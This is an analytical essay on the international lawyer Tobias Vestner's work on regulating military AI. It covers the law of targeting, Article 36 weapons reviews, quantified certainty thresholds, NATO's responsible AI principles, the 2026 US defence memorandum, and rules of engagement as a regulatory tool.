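# Tobias Vestner on governing military AI and responsible AI in defence

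## Vestner's career and the law behind the work on military AI

Tobias Vestner is an international lawyer who directs the Research and Policy Advice Department of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss-supported foundation, and heads its Security and Law Programme. Since 2021 he has written about military AI, meaning any AI that armed forces use, from logistics software to systems that select and attack targets.

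Vestner argues throughout these writings that states can govern most military AI by making their existing law and military procedures more specific. In *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a post on Articles of War, the blog of West Point's Lieber Institute, he writes that international law applies to military AI but offers no specific guidance on it. He proposes using rules of engagement (ROE), the instructions that authorise or limit the use of force in an operation, to fill that gap. In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021), Vestner and Rossi had already taken a similar approach to the legal check that states run on new weapons, and identified what would have to change for that check to work on AI.

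Vestner opens the 2024 post by calling for new regulation of military AI. But most of his work concerns the steps between general rules and the people who operate the systems, and his career partly explains why.

According to the Graduate Institute's *Curriculum Vitae* for Vestner, he spent a year from May 2010 as a legal trainee in the Law of Armed Conflict Section of the Swiss defence department, where he trained officers in international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. From 2011 to 2014 he was a policy adviser on export controls at the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs and took part in the UN negotiations of the Arms Trade Treaty. The treaty, adopted in 2013, requires governments to assess whether someone could use conventional arms to commit serious violations of humanitarian law before they license the export of those arms. Officials need a procedure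 for turning that requirement into licensing decisions. Vestner was the principal author of the Swiss government's report on ratifying the treaty, and in 2019 he published a study of how states were implementing its export assessments. His interest in procedure therefore seems to predate his interest in AI.

Vestner joined GCSP in September 2016 as head of Security and Law and became research director in March 2022. He has also been a reserve legal adviser in the Armed Forces Staff of the Swiss army since October 2016. He held fellowships in the legal office of SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters for operations, and at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute; Just Security's *Tobias Vestner* lists both as past roles. CISAC's *Tobias Vestner* lists him as a current affiliate of Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, and GCSP's *Dr Tobias Vestner* adds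 a visiting professorship at Sciences Po in Paris. His GCSP post is current as of 31 July 2026, the date of Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*. Much of his experience comes from Swiss and NATO legal offices, which helps him judge what a military staff can use but raises the question of how well his proposals would work in armed forces that have few lawyers or little interest in their advice.

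### GCSP and the Geneva Process on AI Principles

The Swiss Confederation established GCSP in 1995, building on a training course for government officials. Switzerland is not a member of NATO, but it joined the alliance's Partnership for Peace in 1996, and GCSP's *About Us* describes the centre as a Swiss contribution to that programme. Fifty-five member states and the Canton of Geneva now govern the foundation, according to GCSP's *Building Peace Together* (2026). The members include the United States, China, India, Pakistan, Ukraine and Belarus, but not Russia. About a quarter of the annual funding comes from third parties, including several member governments, and the Swiss parliament sets the federal funding for the Geneva centres every four years.

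Teaching is a large part of GCSP's work, and more than 1,200 people a year take its courses. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) lists diplomats, government officials and members of the armed forces among the intended audience. According to GCSP's *Executive Education* (2026), the longest course lasts eight months and can lead to a master's degree with the University of Geneva, and more than 60% of the courses are tailored to a particular client. The centre also hosts discreet dialogues on security problems, where participants can test ideas without committing a state to them. Some bring officials together with outside experts ("Track 1.5"), and others involve only people outside government ("Track 2"). Vestner's department provides research and policy advice to states, international organisations and firms.

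The centre's main project on military AI combined research with this habit of convening people. By 2022 the US Department of Defense, NATO and the European Union had all adopted principles for military AI, such as responsibility, traceability and reliability. So had the Group of Governmental Experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapons at the UN. GCSP's *The Geneva Process on AI Principles* calls such principles few, vague and heterogeneous. The process was to clarify what they mean, how armed forces can put them into practice and how they relate to international law, and it approached those questions from legal, technical, ethical and military angles. (Vestner's own view, in a post of November 2022, was that the principles were relatively homogeneous. Vagueness seems the sounder complaint.)

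A legal workshop on 13 and 14 June 2022 brought together nineteen experts, with representatives of NATO, the EU, the International Committee of the Red Cross and several states. They looked for connections between the principles and general international law, humanitarian law and human rights law. At a second workshop on 29 and 30 November, twenty-five technical experts from NATO, governments, industry and academia worked through use cases to see how engineers and armed forces could apply the principles at each stage of design, development and use. GCSP and the Swiss mission to NATO presented observations from both workshops at a working breakfast at NATO on 15 December.

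Most of the published results appeared as a series of articles on the blog Articles of War. Vestner and the West Point law professor Sean Watts introduced the series in *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022). The contributors do not all reach the same conclusions. Daniel Trusilo argued that unpredictable behaviour in the parts of an AI system may make the whole more reliable. Juliette François-Blouin examined how bias in a system can affect compliance with targeting law. Michael Meier's article, which bears most directly on Vestner's approach, argued that legal reviews of weapons can help to ensure responsible AI but cannot be the only mechanism for it.

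The process produced signed articles and a network of specialists, but it had no mandate to produce rules. GCSP says the experts at the legal workshop came from Europe, Oceania and the Americas. It mentions no one from Asia or Africa, which matters because the organisers hoped the project's principles would support international regulation.

### The law of targeting, with a bridge as the example

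International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, applies to all sides of a war, whoever started it. The law of targeting is the part that covers choosing and attacking targets. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out much of it.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a bridge. Enemy supply trucks cross it at night on their way to the front, and villagers cross it by day to reach a market.

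The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. A bridge is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The supply trucks probably satisfy the first condition, but whether the second is met can change within a week. If the enemy has opened another crossing upstream, destroying this one may achieve nothing. Attackers must assess the people on the bridge separately. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the hostilities, and when in doubt an attacker must presume that a person is a civilian. Soldiers who are surrendering, or whose wounds have put them out of the fight, are also protected.

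Even if the bridge is a lawful target, proportionality may rule out the attack. The commander must compare the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage with the concrete and direct military advantage expected from the attack. If the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage, the attack is unlawful. Both quantities are forecasts with no common unit, and Additional Protocol I does not specify how many villagers may die for, say, a three-day delay in enemy supplies.

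Precautions concern how the commander plans and carries out the attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that minimise civilian harm, and call off the strike if the facts turn out to be different. They must also give civilians an effective warning where circumstances permit. Here these duties favour a strike at night, when the market is closed, and perhaps a smaller bomb on one span. Defenders have duties too, such as keeping military objectives away from populated areas as far as feasible.

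Davit Khachatryan argues that when militaries use AI, proportionality calls for a clear record of what information the system used, which options people considered and how they weighed expected civilian harm against military advantage. He also argues that precaution calls for a new assessment whenever the software or its data change. Wanting such a record is reasonable, though Additional Protocol I does not expressly require one.

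Lawyers commonly assess such decisions by what a "reasonable commander" would have concluded from the information available at the time. If a bus that nobody could have foreseen drives onto the bridge as the bomb falls, the deaths alone do not make the attack unlawful. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, describes this standard as relatively subjective. He means that it leaves room for judgement, since two reasonable commanders could look at the same bridge and decide differently. A commander's honest but unreasonable belief is still not enough to meet the standard.

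Legal rules that leave room for judgement cause trouble for AI because software needs precise parameters. Someone has to convert a qualitative judgement, such as "excessive", into something a system can process. Vestner bases his whole argument about targeting law on this tension.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies earlier. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must conduct a legal review to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. In the bridge example, reviewers would have examined the type of missile, and any software that guides it, long before anyone chose a target. Their approval would not make the strike lawful, because the commander must still apply the three rules to it.

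### Treaty, custom and policy

As a treaty, Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it. This matters for the examples in Vestner's 2024 post for Articles of War, which are an American missile, a Turkish drone and two Israeli targeting systems, because the United States, Turkey and Israel have not joined.

Customary international law also binds such states, so they are not free to bomb the bridge as they like. Custom arises when states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call opinio juris. The core of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions is customary law. The customary status of Article 36 is much less certain. Scholars disagree about it, as Vestner and his former GCSP colleague Nicolò Borgesano note in Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), and there is some evidence for a narrower customary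 duty. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, still treats the point as one to examine. A state outside the treaty may still review its weapons as domestic policy, as the United States does under a Department of Defense directive.

Policy has the least legal force of the three. Suppose every army in an alliance decided that a human must approve each strike on a bridge. If they did so because they thought it prudent or ethical, the practice would lack opinio juris (the belief that the law requires it), and any of them could drop it. If they came to say that the law demanded it, and enough other states did the same for the same reason, a customary rule could form.

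Vestner applied this reasoning to the AI principles of states and NATO in Articles of War's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022). Because the principles are policies, they do not in themselves express opinio juris, although conduct that follows them can count as state practice. He found that neither element had crystallised at the time. He prefers to call principles that several governments have adopted together "politically binding commitments" rather than "soft law", the term some lawyers would use, because soft law has no clear definition and the states did not intend to create legal obligations. A government can rewrite its national policy alone. NATO's principles are harder to amend because NATO adopted them by consensus, but they are still easier to amend than a rule of international law.

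### Autonomous weapons and decision support

Lethal autonomous weapon systems can select and engage targets without further human action, though states have not agreed on a single definition. Vestner's examples are the US Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can reportedly select and engage targets autonomously, and a Turkish Kargu-2 drone that allegedly pursued and attacked people in Libya in March 2020 without an operator's direct control. Decision-support systems analyse information or recommend a course of action, and a person decides what to do with the result. Examples include Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which support targeting decisions, and the American Project Maven, which detects, classifies and tracks objects in video.

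A decision-support system might count trucks in drone footage of the bridge, propose the bridge as a target and estimate how many civilians cross at each hour. The commander could check the footage, ask about the market and reject the target. The commander might instead release an autonomous weapon over the river with instructions to attack any military truck on the bridge, and no person would see the particular truck before the strike. The same three rules apply to both systems, but with the autonomous weapon people have to exercise much of their judgement earlier, when they set the instructions and limits and decide to launch.

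Diplomatic talks on military AI long concentrated on autonomous weapons. In 2022 Vestner and Watts pointed out that armed forces were bringing AI into a much broader range of tasks. The UN General Assembly addressed this broader use in resolution 79/239 of 2024. According to Articles of War's *CyCon 2025 Series*, it recognised that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, from research to review after use.

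The line between the two kinds of system is also less firm in practice. People tend to over-rely on a machine's recommendations, which is known as automation bias, and Vestner counts this among the major challenges of using AI in targeting. If a commander spends only a few seconds on each recommendation, it is hard to say how much of the reasonable commander's judgement remains. Article 36 covers weapons, means and methods of warfare, and it is unclear whether a program that only gives advice is one of them.

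## Legal reviews of AI weapons and the effect of AI on targeting law

Buchan judges whether an advisory program needs a legal review by its role in targeting. Buchan uses a definition of "means of warfare" that covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. This includes Lavender and Gospel, because they help people find enemy fighters and buildings, even though people make the final decision. It excludes software that maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate. The United States might reach a different conclusion about Lavender and Gospel, since it reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Vestner's work with Altea Rossi concerns what reviewers should look for in such systems.

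### What reviewers have to check

Reviewers of an ordinary bomb mainly check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether an attacker can aim it at a military objective. They can leave distinction, proportionality and precautions to the commander because the bomb does not assess its target. Software that labels a vehicle as a military truck performs part of that assessment. Vestner and Rossi therefore argued in 2021 that when AI has a role in targeting, reviewers must also assess whether the system complies with targeting law. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* is more cautious, saying that these rules may become relevant to reviews, as may human rights law, environmental law and space law.

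Reviewers can assess a system only if they know how it will behave, which is harder to predict for AI than for a bomb. Vestner and Rossi want engineers to address this through verification and validation, a technical process that generally comes before the legal review. Verification tests whether a system meets its specification, and validation tests whether it suits its intended use. A truck classifier might pass verification by labelling 95% of a test set correctly, then fail validation because the test set contained no farm vehicles.

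Buchan is less confident about what testing can establish. A neural network may distinguish soldiers from civilians very well in trials, but if no one can explain why, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". An enemy can also alter a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. Buchan expects technical experts to satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to restrict the system to defensive tasks or stable surroundings, require direct human control, or refuse approval.

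In the last step of their argument, Vestner and Rossi say that someone has to translate the law into technical specifications before a system can apply it, and that the legal and technical assessments become one at that point. If a specification requires a classifier to report a truck only when its confidence exceeds a certain figure, an engineer who tests that setting is also testing whether the system follows the state's understanding of doubt.

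This seems right for any rule that people can write as a specification, but the test shows only whether the classifier respects the figure, not whether the figure was lawful. If lawyers are brought in only after verification and validation, engineers may already have made the most important legal decision, so lawyers would need to be present when the engineers write the specification. Buchan keeps the two assessments separate. Article 36 requires a legal review, and the reviewers need only understand the technology well enough to work with experts.

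Even a good review may not prevent unlawful attacks. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that Lavender and Gospel, used in Gaza, could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of Article 36, and that the greater problem is how Israeli forces have used them. Buchan proposes that reviewers attach conditions to their approval, though these help only if commanders follow them. For example, if an armed robotic vehicle distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed in good weather but not at high speed in bad weather, commanders should receive a checklist that reflects this. For Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that reportedly tracks people to their homes, Buchan would have the review warn of excessive civilian harm and require a careful damage assessment before each attack.

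### When a retrained system needs another review

In their 2025 post for Articles of War, Vestner and Borgesano take lessons from cyber weapons, which change often, as AI weapons do. They want reviews to begin as early as possible. A state that develops its own system should start at the conception stage, and a state that buys one should review it while considering the offer, even if the seller's government has already done so. For updates, they borrow a test from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert manual on international law in cyber operations. "Significant changes" require a new review, but minor changes that leave the system's operational effects the same do not. They admit that the two are hard to distinguish.

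Suppose an army has approved a classifier that labels vehicles in daytime drone video, and engineers retrain it on thermal images for use at night. The code hardly changes and the task is still to find military trucks, but a bus and an army truck may look more alike in thermal images than in daylight. If the old version mislabelled two buses in 100 and the new one mislabels six, the change clearly affects operations. Even if the error rates match, the first reviewers never considered night use, so a new review seems necessary. Retraining on more daytime video from the same cameras is more likely to count as a minor change, but engineers would have to test the result to be sure. Whether the legal duty arises then depends on the technical test, which supports Vestner and Rossi's view that the technical and legal assessments merge.

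Buchan proposes much the same standard, a "material change". Under this standard, software that defends a state's networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' own networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. Buchan rejects the continuous review that some states and scholars favour. Australia, for example, plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. The material-change standard works well for software released in versions but less well for a system that keeps learning in the field, because many small changes could add up to a large one without any single update looking material.

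Vestner and Borgesano also think Germany's reviews of cyber tools could be a useful model for AI. Germany conducts these reviews alongside operational planning and combines them with the duty to take precautions. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge to review AI on the battlefield, or access to people who do. In the classifier example, an adviser in the field could find out whether buses use a road at night but probably couldn't judge the retraining. A central team could test the new version and set its limits, and the adviser could check that the mission stays within them.

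It is also uncertain how many states would do any of this. More than 170 have joined Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 are known to conduct reviews. The United States expressly denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, and Israel praises legal reviews without calling them a customary duty. Buchan finds a narrower obligation in the customary duty to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. This obligation would require states to check a weapon against that law before fielding it but, unlike Article 36, would not apply while they are still studying or developing the weapon.

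### How legal judgements become numbers

Vestner's chapter on targeting, which he released as a working paper in March 2024, also starts from the translation of law into specifications. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization* (Vestner, 2025) presents the same thesis in the version for a 2026 book on international law and technological change.

Vestner uses "mechanisation" to mean that targeting comes to depend on data and algorithms, which makes its procedures more mechanical. People may keep as much control as before. Even if programmers copy existing practice exactly, the process becomes mechanical because a machine now carries it out.

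Vestner describes AI's effect on targeting law as "objectivisation". To program a vague rule, a state has to define how it applies in particular situations, often with a number. He expects statistical certainty, at levels that armed forces set in advance, to replace the standard of the reasonable commander. He thinks these definitions are more likely to spread to human decisions than to apply only to AI, because it is simpler to use one set throughout an organisation.

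Under Additional Protocol I, objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, are presumed civilian in case of doubt, but the treaty does not specify how much doubt is enough. Vestner suggests that armed forces could set a threshold, for instance 80% certainty that an object contributes effectively to military action. The threshold could vary with the situation, the target or the possible civilian harm, but he argues that it could never be below 50%, since uncertainty would then exceed certainty. No treaty contains either figure.

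Direct participation in hostilities is harder to assess. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which remains controversial, sets three conditions: sufficient harm, a direct causal link and a connection to the conflict. Vestner regards the first two as observable. The third depends heavily on what a person seems to intend, and he expects armed forces to infer this from behaviour by comparing sensor data with predefined patterns. He likens this to "signature strikes", in which attackers target unidentified people because their activities fit a profile.

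The same behaviour can have different purposes. A man digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb or repairing an irrigation channel. A related question is whether a wounded soldier intends to keep fighting. Vestner predicts that users of algorithms will either infer this intention or disregard it. Disregarding it would replace part of the legal test with something easier to measure.

In a hypothetical example, Vestner suggests that a force might treat a precaution as unfeasible if it has less than a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm and conflicts starkly with military constraints. This example leaves out how many people are at risk. A warning with a 15% chance of sparing 40 people falls below the threshold, but it would save six people on average, while a warning with a 50% chance of sparing four would save two.

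In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) offers a better way to use numbers here, considering a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. If a slower calculation halved a system's false identifications, it would prevent 20 errors in every 200 proposed targets when 20% of proposals are wrong, but only one when 1% are wrong. In the second case, the same delay may not be worth it.

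### The proportionality model

Armed forces already quantify part of the proportionality assessment. The US military's collateral damage methodology estimates how many civilians an attack may kill or injure, but the commander still decides whether that number is excessive. Vestner thinks AI will lead forces to quantify this judgement too, and cites a model that Tomasz Zurek and colleagues published in 2022.

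As Vestner describes it, the model compares expected civilian harm with military advantage, which includes ground gained, disruption of the enemy, the safety of the attacker's own troops and several other factors. Each value has a numerical weight for its importance, and the calculation also includes probabilities.

Vestner's account of the final comparison is hard to accept as it stands. Under this account, harm is excessive when the attack promotes civilians' lives and property less than it promotes military advantage. Taken literally, this would make the same harm more likely to be excessive when the target is more valuable, which reverses the legal rule. A model that followed the rule would have to weigh expected harm against expected advantage and define how large an imbalance is "excessive".

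In a simple version with invented numbers, the result depends almost entirely on the judgement of whoever decides how to weigh lives against days of delay. An attack on a bridge has a 50% chance of killing four villagers, so the expected loss is two lives. It has a 70% chance of delaying enemy supplies by three days, so the expected delay is 2.1 days. If one life weighs as much as one day of delay, the advantage slightly exceeds the harm, but if it weighs as much as two days, the harm is almost twice the advantage.

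Autonomous weapons also complicate the timing of proportionality assessments. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that nobody can assess proportionality until there is a specific target, because civilian harm and military advantage both depend on the target and its surroundings. If the weapon chooses its target after launch, the assessment must also happen after launch. A force could bring people back into the process, which would slow it down, or leave the assessment to the machine, which Sari considers beyond current AI. It could also program the weapon to withdraw whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This avoids having to quantify how much harm is excessive, but it severely limits what the weapon can do.

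### What 80% certainty would mean

If a force attacked 100 objects, each with an accurate confidence score of exactly 80%, about 20 of the attacks would hit something that was not a lawful target. In practice many objects would score above the 80% threshold, and if the average score were 92%, about eight attacks would be mistaken. The number could be much higher if the system were overconfident. The number of deaths would depend on what was hit, since one mistaken target might be an empty shed and another a house with a family inside.

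Accuracy in tests is also different from certainty about a particular person. A classifier might flag 90% of fighters and wrongly flag 1% of civilians. In a district of 10,000 people with 1,000 fighters, it would flag 900 fighters and 90 civilians, so a flagged person would be a fighter about 91% of the time. In a district of the same size with 100 fighters, the same software would flag 90 fighters and 99 civilians, and the figure would fall to about 48%, below even Vestner's minimum. A force using his threshold would need to know roughly how many fighters live in each place.

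Wolf explains that such systems make these errors because they often rely on proxy features, which correlate with being a lawful target but do not make a person one. According to disputed press reports, Lavender used signs such as frequent changes of phone and gave most residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Raising the threshold on such a score protects more civilians but misses more fighters. In one of Wolf's examples, 99% of people who match every feature are lawful targets, but half of all lawful targets do not match every feature. Wolf would have the commander weigh the two kinds of error. The commander can also reduce errors without moving the threshold, by choosing better features or giving a human operator independent information to check.

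Any certainty threshold for attacking implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. A force that sets its threshold at 80% treats a mistaken attack as four times as bad as letting a real target go. At 90% it is nine times as bad, and at 50% the two errors are equally bad. This helps to explain why Sari calls the search for a fixed threshold "misconceived". The certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the risk that a mistake would create. Both differ between a rocket launcher about to fire and a parked truck. Vestner allows for different thresholds, so the disagreement is partly about whether a force can foresee enough situations to set them in advance.

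States do not agree even on how to word the standard. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, which is close to Vestner's 50% floor. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, the United Kingdom gives the target the benefit of the doubt when that doubt is "substantial", and the United States asks for an honest, good-faith belief. Only Norway's wording converts easily into a percentage.

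### Whether changed practice changes the law

Human Rights Watch and others argue that nobody can quantify the targeting rules, so people must always make the decisions. Vestner replies that AI can work within the law only if someone specifies and quantifies the law, and he points to tools that already do so in part. This is a good answer to the claim that armed forces won't produce such numbers, but it doesn't show that the numbers capture what the law requires. According to the US military's own manual, weighing harm against advantage is often a comparison "between unlike quantities and values".

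The ICRC's position is close to Human Rights Watch's. It accepts that machines can perform technical tasks but wants people to determine whether a target is lawful. Sari thinks this misdescribes the duty to verify targets, which has several parts that people and machines can share. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, searches an area for radar signals and compares them with a library of hostile air-defence systems. People have already decided that such radars are military objectives, and the signal defines the category. A weapon that recognises vehicles by learned visual features has a less direct basis for its decision. Relying on numbers therefore seems much safer for radars than for judgements about civilians' intentions, and Vestner's chapter would be stronger if it distinguished more sharply between such cases.

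Vestner predicts new military practice and also concludes that humanitarian law itself is evolving, with the meaning of its concepts changing even if the wording does not. He expects allies to share their procedures, which could produce common standards, but recognises that some states may prefer to keep the law vague.

Shared settings would not create a customary rule without opinio juris, the same condition Vestner applied to the AI principles in 2022. Sari treats existing military standards for identifying targets as policy instruments that do not prove a legal threshold, and an 80% setting would presumably have the same status. Buchan notes that states usually keep their legal reviews confidential. If they also keep their thresholds confidential, other governments cannot accept or reject them. As for the treaty rules, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives weight to later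 practice when it establishes the parties' agreement on what a provision means, and a few armies using similar software is far from enough to establish that.

AI could still change what the existing law requires in a given attack. Feasible precautions are those that are practically possible at the time. Wolf and Sari both cite a war crimes tribunal's committee that expected commanders to use available technical means to identify targets. If a reliable classifier can tell a bus from an army truck at night, a commander who has one and ignores it may be acting unreasonably, even though the same decision would have been lawful ten years earlier. The legal standard would be the same, and no new opinio juris would be needed.

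## From responsible AI principles to rules of engagement

Armed forces use AI for more than targeting, and governments have adopted responsible AI principles for all of these uses, from vehicle maintenance to missiles. NATO's members agreed on six such principles in October 2021 and promised to follow them throughout an AI system's life.

The first is lawfulness, which means AI must comply with national and international law. People must use appropriate judgement and care and remain clearly responsible for the system (responsibility and accountability). They must also be able to understand and review it to an appropriate degree (explainability and traceability). Developers must define what a system is for and test it for that use (reliability). They must also build it so that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off (governability), and try to minimise unintended bias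 (bias mitigation).

In 2022, Vestner described lawfulness as unique to NATO's list, which is true only of lawfulness as a separate, named principle. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compared seven sets of principles and found a version of lawfulness in all four multinational ones, including the guiding principles on autonomous weapons that states endorsed in 2019. The American, British and Singaporean lists leave it out, but those governments accept a duty to obey the law. Naming lawfulness as a principle creates no new obligation, but Liivoja thinks it makes clear that obeying the law is necessary but not sufficient for responsible use.

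### Six links between the principles and international law

In his November 2022 post for Articles of War, written after the first Geneva Process workshop, Vestner set out six ways the principles relate to international law.

Compliance means that neither the principles nor the steps a state takes to carry them out may breach the law. For example, a force that collects information about its staff for accountability must still respect its human rights obligations on data protection.

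Application means using the principles to work out what general rules require of AI. Humanitarian law does not expressly require human control over software, because states wrote it before the technology existed. Vestner says the principle of governability affirms that human judgement or meaningful human control is essential. NATO's version of the principle requires "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to deactivate a system. The Department of Defense, which adopted five principles in February 2020, also requires that it can disengage or deactivate systems that misbehave. Both texts require less than Vestner suggests, because people could have the power to switch a system off and still have very little say in what it attacks.

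Implementation concerns the technical conditions needed to obey the law. A weapon that does not work as intended or that an enemy can easily interfere with may hit civilians, so testing for reliability also helps a state meet its legal duties.

The principles complement the law when they require more than it does. A government might require a person in the decision-making loop for ethical reasons, even if it believes that the law permits an attack without one.

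Vestner uses "clarification" to mean that the principles show what states do and what they would like the rules to be. NATO's list is evidence of both, even for members without national principles.

Finally, the principles could shape the law, for example if the ability to switch off misbehaving systems became a customary duty.

Liivoja's comparison shows that a single principle can relate to the law in several ways. Reliability supports the duty to take precautions, because commanders can hardly spare civilians if they cannot anticipate what a weapon will do. But it also protects the weapon's own crew, which humanitarian law does not address, although human rights law may. A system prone to friendly fire does not meet the principle of governability, yet it breaks no rule of humanitarian law. Traceability may not be a legal requirement, though it would help investigators after an accident.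 Liivoja therefore warns that the principles can blur the difference between a legal duty, the means of fulfilling it and ordinary prudence. Vestner's six links help to separate these when applied to each requirement within a principle rather than to the principle as a whole.

A government that breaks one of these political commitments may lose its allies' trust, but that alone does not breach international law. Vestner also considers the principles "not granular enough" to serve as implementation measures by themselves. An engineer who knows that a system must be reliable, for example, still does not know how many errors are acceptable, or in what weather. Vestner expected more detailed standards to follow. In October 2022, NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help members put the principles into practice (NATO, 2022).

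### Whether the principles have lasted

Events since 2022 fit Vestner's view that NATO's principles are harder to change than a single state's policy. When NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, it kept all six principles and called for faster adoption of AI in line with them. In its digital strategy, published in January, it again listed adherence to principles of responsible use as a priority (NATO, 2026).

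The United States moved further in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, said it was clarifying "Responsible AI" under a heading about replacing utopian idealism with realism. The department is to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", and officials must bring existing AI policy into line with the memorandum. The secretary also wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

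Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the obstacles that the strategy was meant to remove. The strategy's text does not go quite that far, and it neither names nor repeals the 2020 principles. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Congress's audit office, still describes Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing those principles. But the contract clause weakens what Vestner calls "complement", because suppliers can no longer insist on limits stricter than the law, although the department can still impose such limits on itself.

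Its capacity to do so looks limited. The office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, when the department reported 378 uses of AI (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). Officials acknowledge that projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). In June President Trump nevertheless ordered the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). So far, NATO's largest military power is a weak example of the consistent state practice that Vestner hoped the principles would produce.

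### Strategy, doctrine, plans and orders

Before he wrote about the principles, Vestner studied the documents armed forces use to turn political aims into action. *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence* (Vestner, 2021), a working paper that became a handbook chapter in 2024, examines how AI may change each document and how each could help to govern AI.

Military strategy connects a state's political aims with the forces it has. AI could help strategists predict how other countries will react, simulate the course of a conflict and recommend a response. A state can also use its strategy to decide which AI capabilities it wants and why. Vestner observes that having AI has become a strategic aim in itself.

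This is where Vestner sees the greatest dangers. If AI speeds up warfare, each side will be under pressure to delegate more to machines, until events move faster than people can follow. People could then lose control, and an error or accident could escalate into a conflict nobody intended. Because states develop military AI in secret, their rivals may misjudge what they have and start an arms race. He also cites a tabletop exercise in which AI in nuclear command systems proved open to manipulation that could severely damage strategic stability.

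Vestner also reports a more hopeful argument, that if all sides had equally good predictions, human judgement about the hardest choices might become decisive. He points out that this assumes people still have a meaningful part in those choices. He stresses the need for secure systems but proposes little at the strategic level to slow the competition. An army's internal rules can keep its own commanders in control, but they don't limit how fast an opponent acts.

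Doctrine sets out how an armed force believes it should fight. Vestner expects AI to play little part in writing it, because doctrine expresses an institution's values and identity, though software might check whether units follow it. He thinks doctrine has an important role in regulating AI. It can define whether a force regards AI as a tool or as something closer to an agent, forbid the delegation of certain functions, and require meaningful human control in every service. In 2021 he could find only one public document that was called doctrine and dealt with autonomy, a British one on unmanned aircraft.

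Vestner expected AI to affect operational planning more than any other activity in the short to medium term, because planning is slow and staff have time to consider only a few options. A US Army program could already take a commander's rough sketch of an operation, work out the details and test whether it was feasible. Plans must take account of the AI that a force will use, but Vestner gives them only a small role in regulating it. He worries more that AI will present commanders with too many options. If software then filters those options for them, it will already have made part of the decision.

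Orders raise the same problem more acutely. Vestner thinks armed forces will not need formal orders to control AI, since they will control it through programming and operators' inputs. He also doubts that they would let AI command soldiers. But AI recommendations may arrive too fast or be too complex for staff to question. If staff act on them anyway, the system is in effect giving orders. A soldier who receives instructions on a screen may not know whether a person wrote them. Vestner wants doctrine and directives to make the process transparent, which would address the soldier's uncertainty but not the staff's lack of time.

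The paper describes the technology as it stood in 2021, when Vestner could write that only narrow, task-specific AI existed. General-purpose models can now do many kinds of staff work. The Department of War's January memorandum orders the development of AI agents for everything from campaign planning to carrying out attacks, and offers leading commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, note that the Maven Smart System has enabled US forces to significantly increase the volume and tempo of their operations in Iran. Vestner's forecast about planning has held up well, and his concern about unquestioned advice is more urgent now than it was in 2021.

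### The case for rules of engagement

Vestner devoted one chapter of the 2021 study to rules of engagement (ROE), where he suggested a model set of ROE, or a code of conduct, for operators of targeting systems. In his August 2024 post for Articles of War, he put ROE at the centre of a proposal for regulating military AI in general.

Vestner argues that regulation of military AI should be holistic, because political, military and ethical questions matter as well as legal ones. Rules of engagement (ROE) already combine political, military and legal considerations. Regulation should also be specific, because a highly autonomous weapon needs different limits from software that manages health care, and even a single system may need different limits for different tasks. It should be concrete enough to guide behaviour yet flexible enough to adapt as events change. A force can write ROE for a single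 mission and usually specifies in them which level of command may change each limit.

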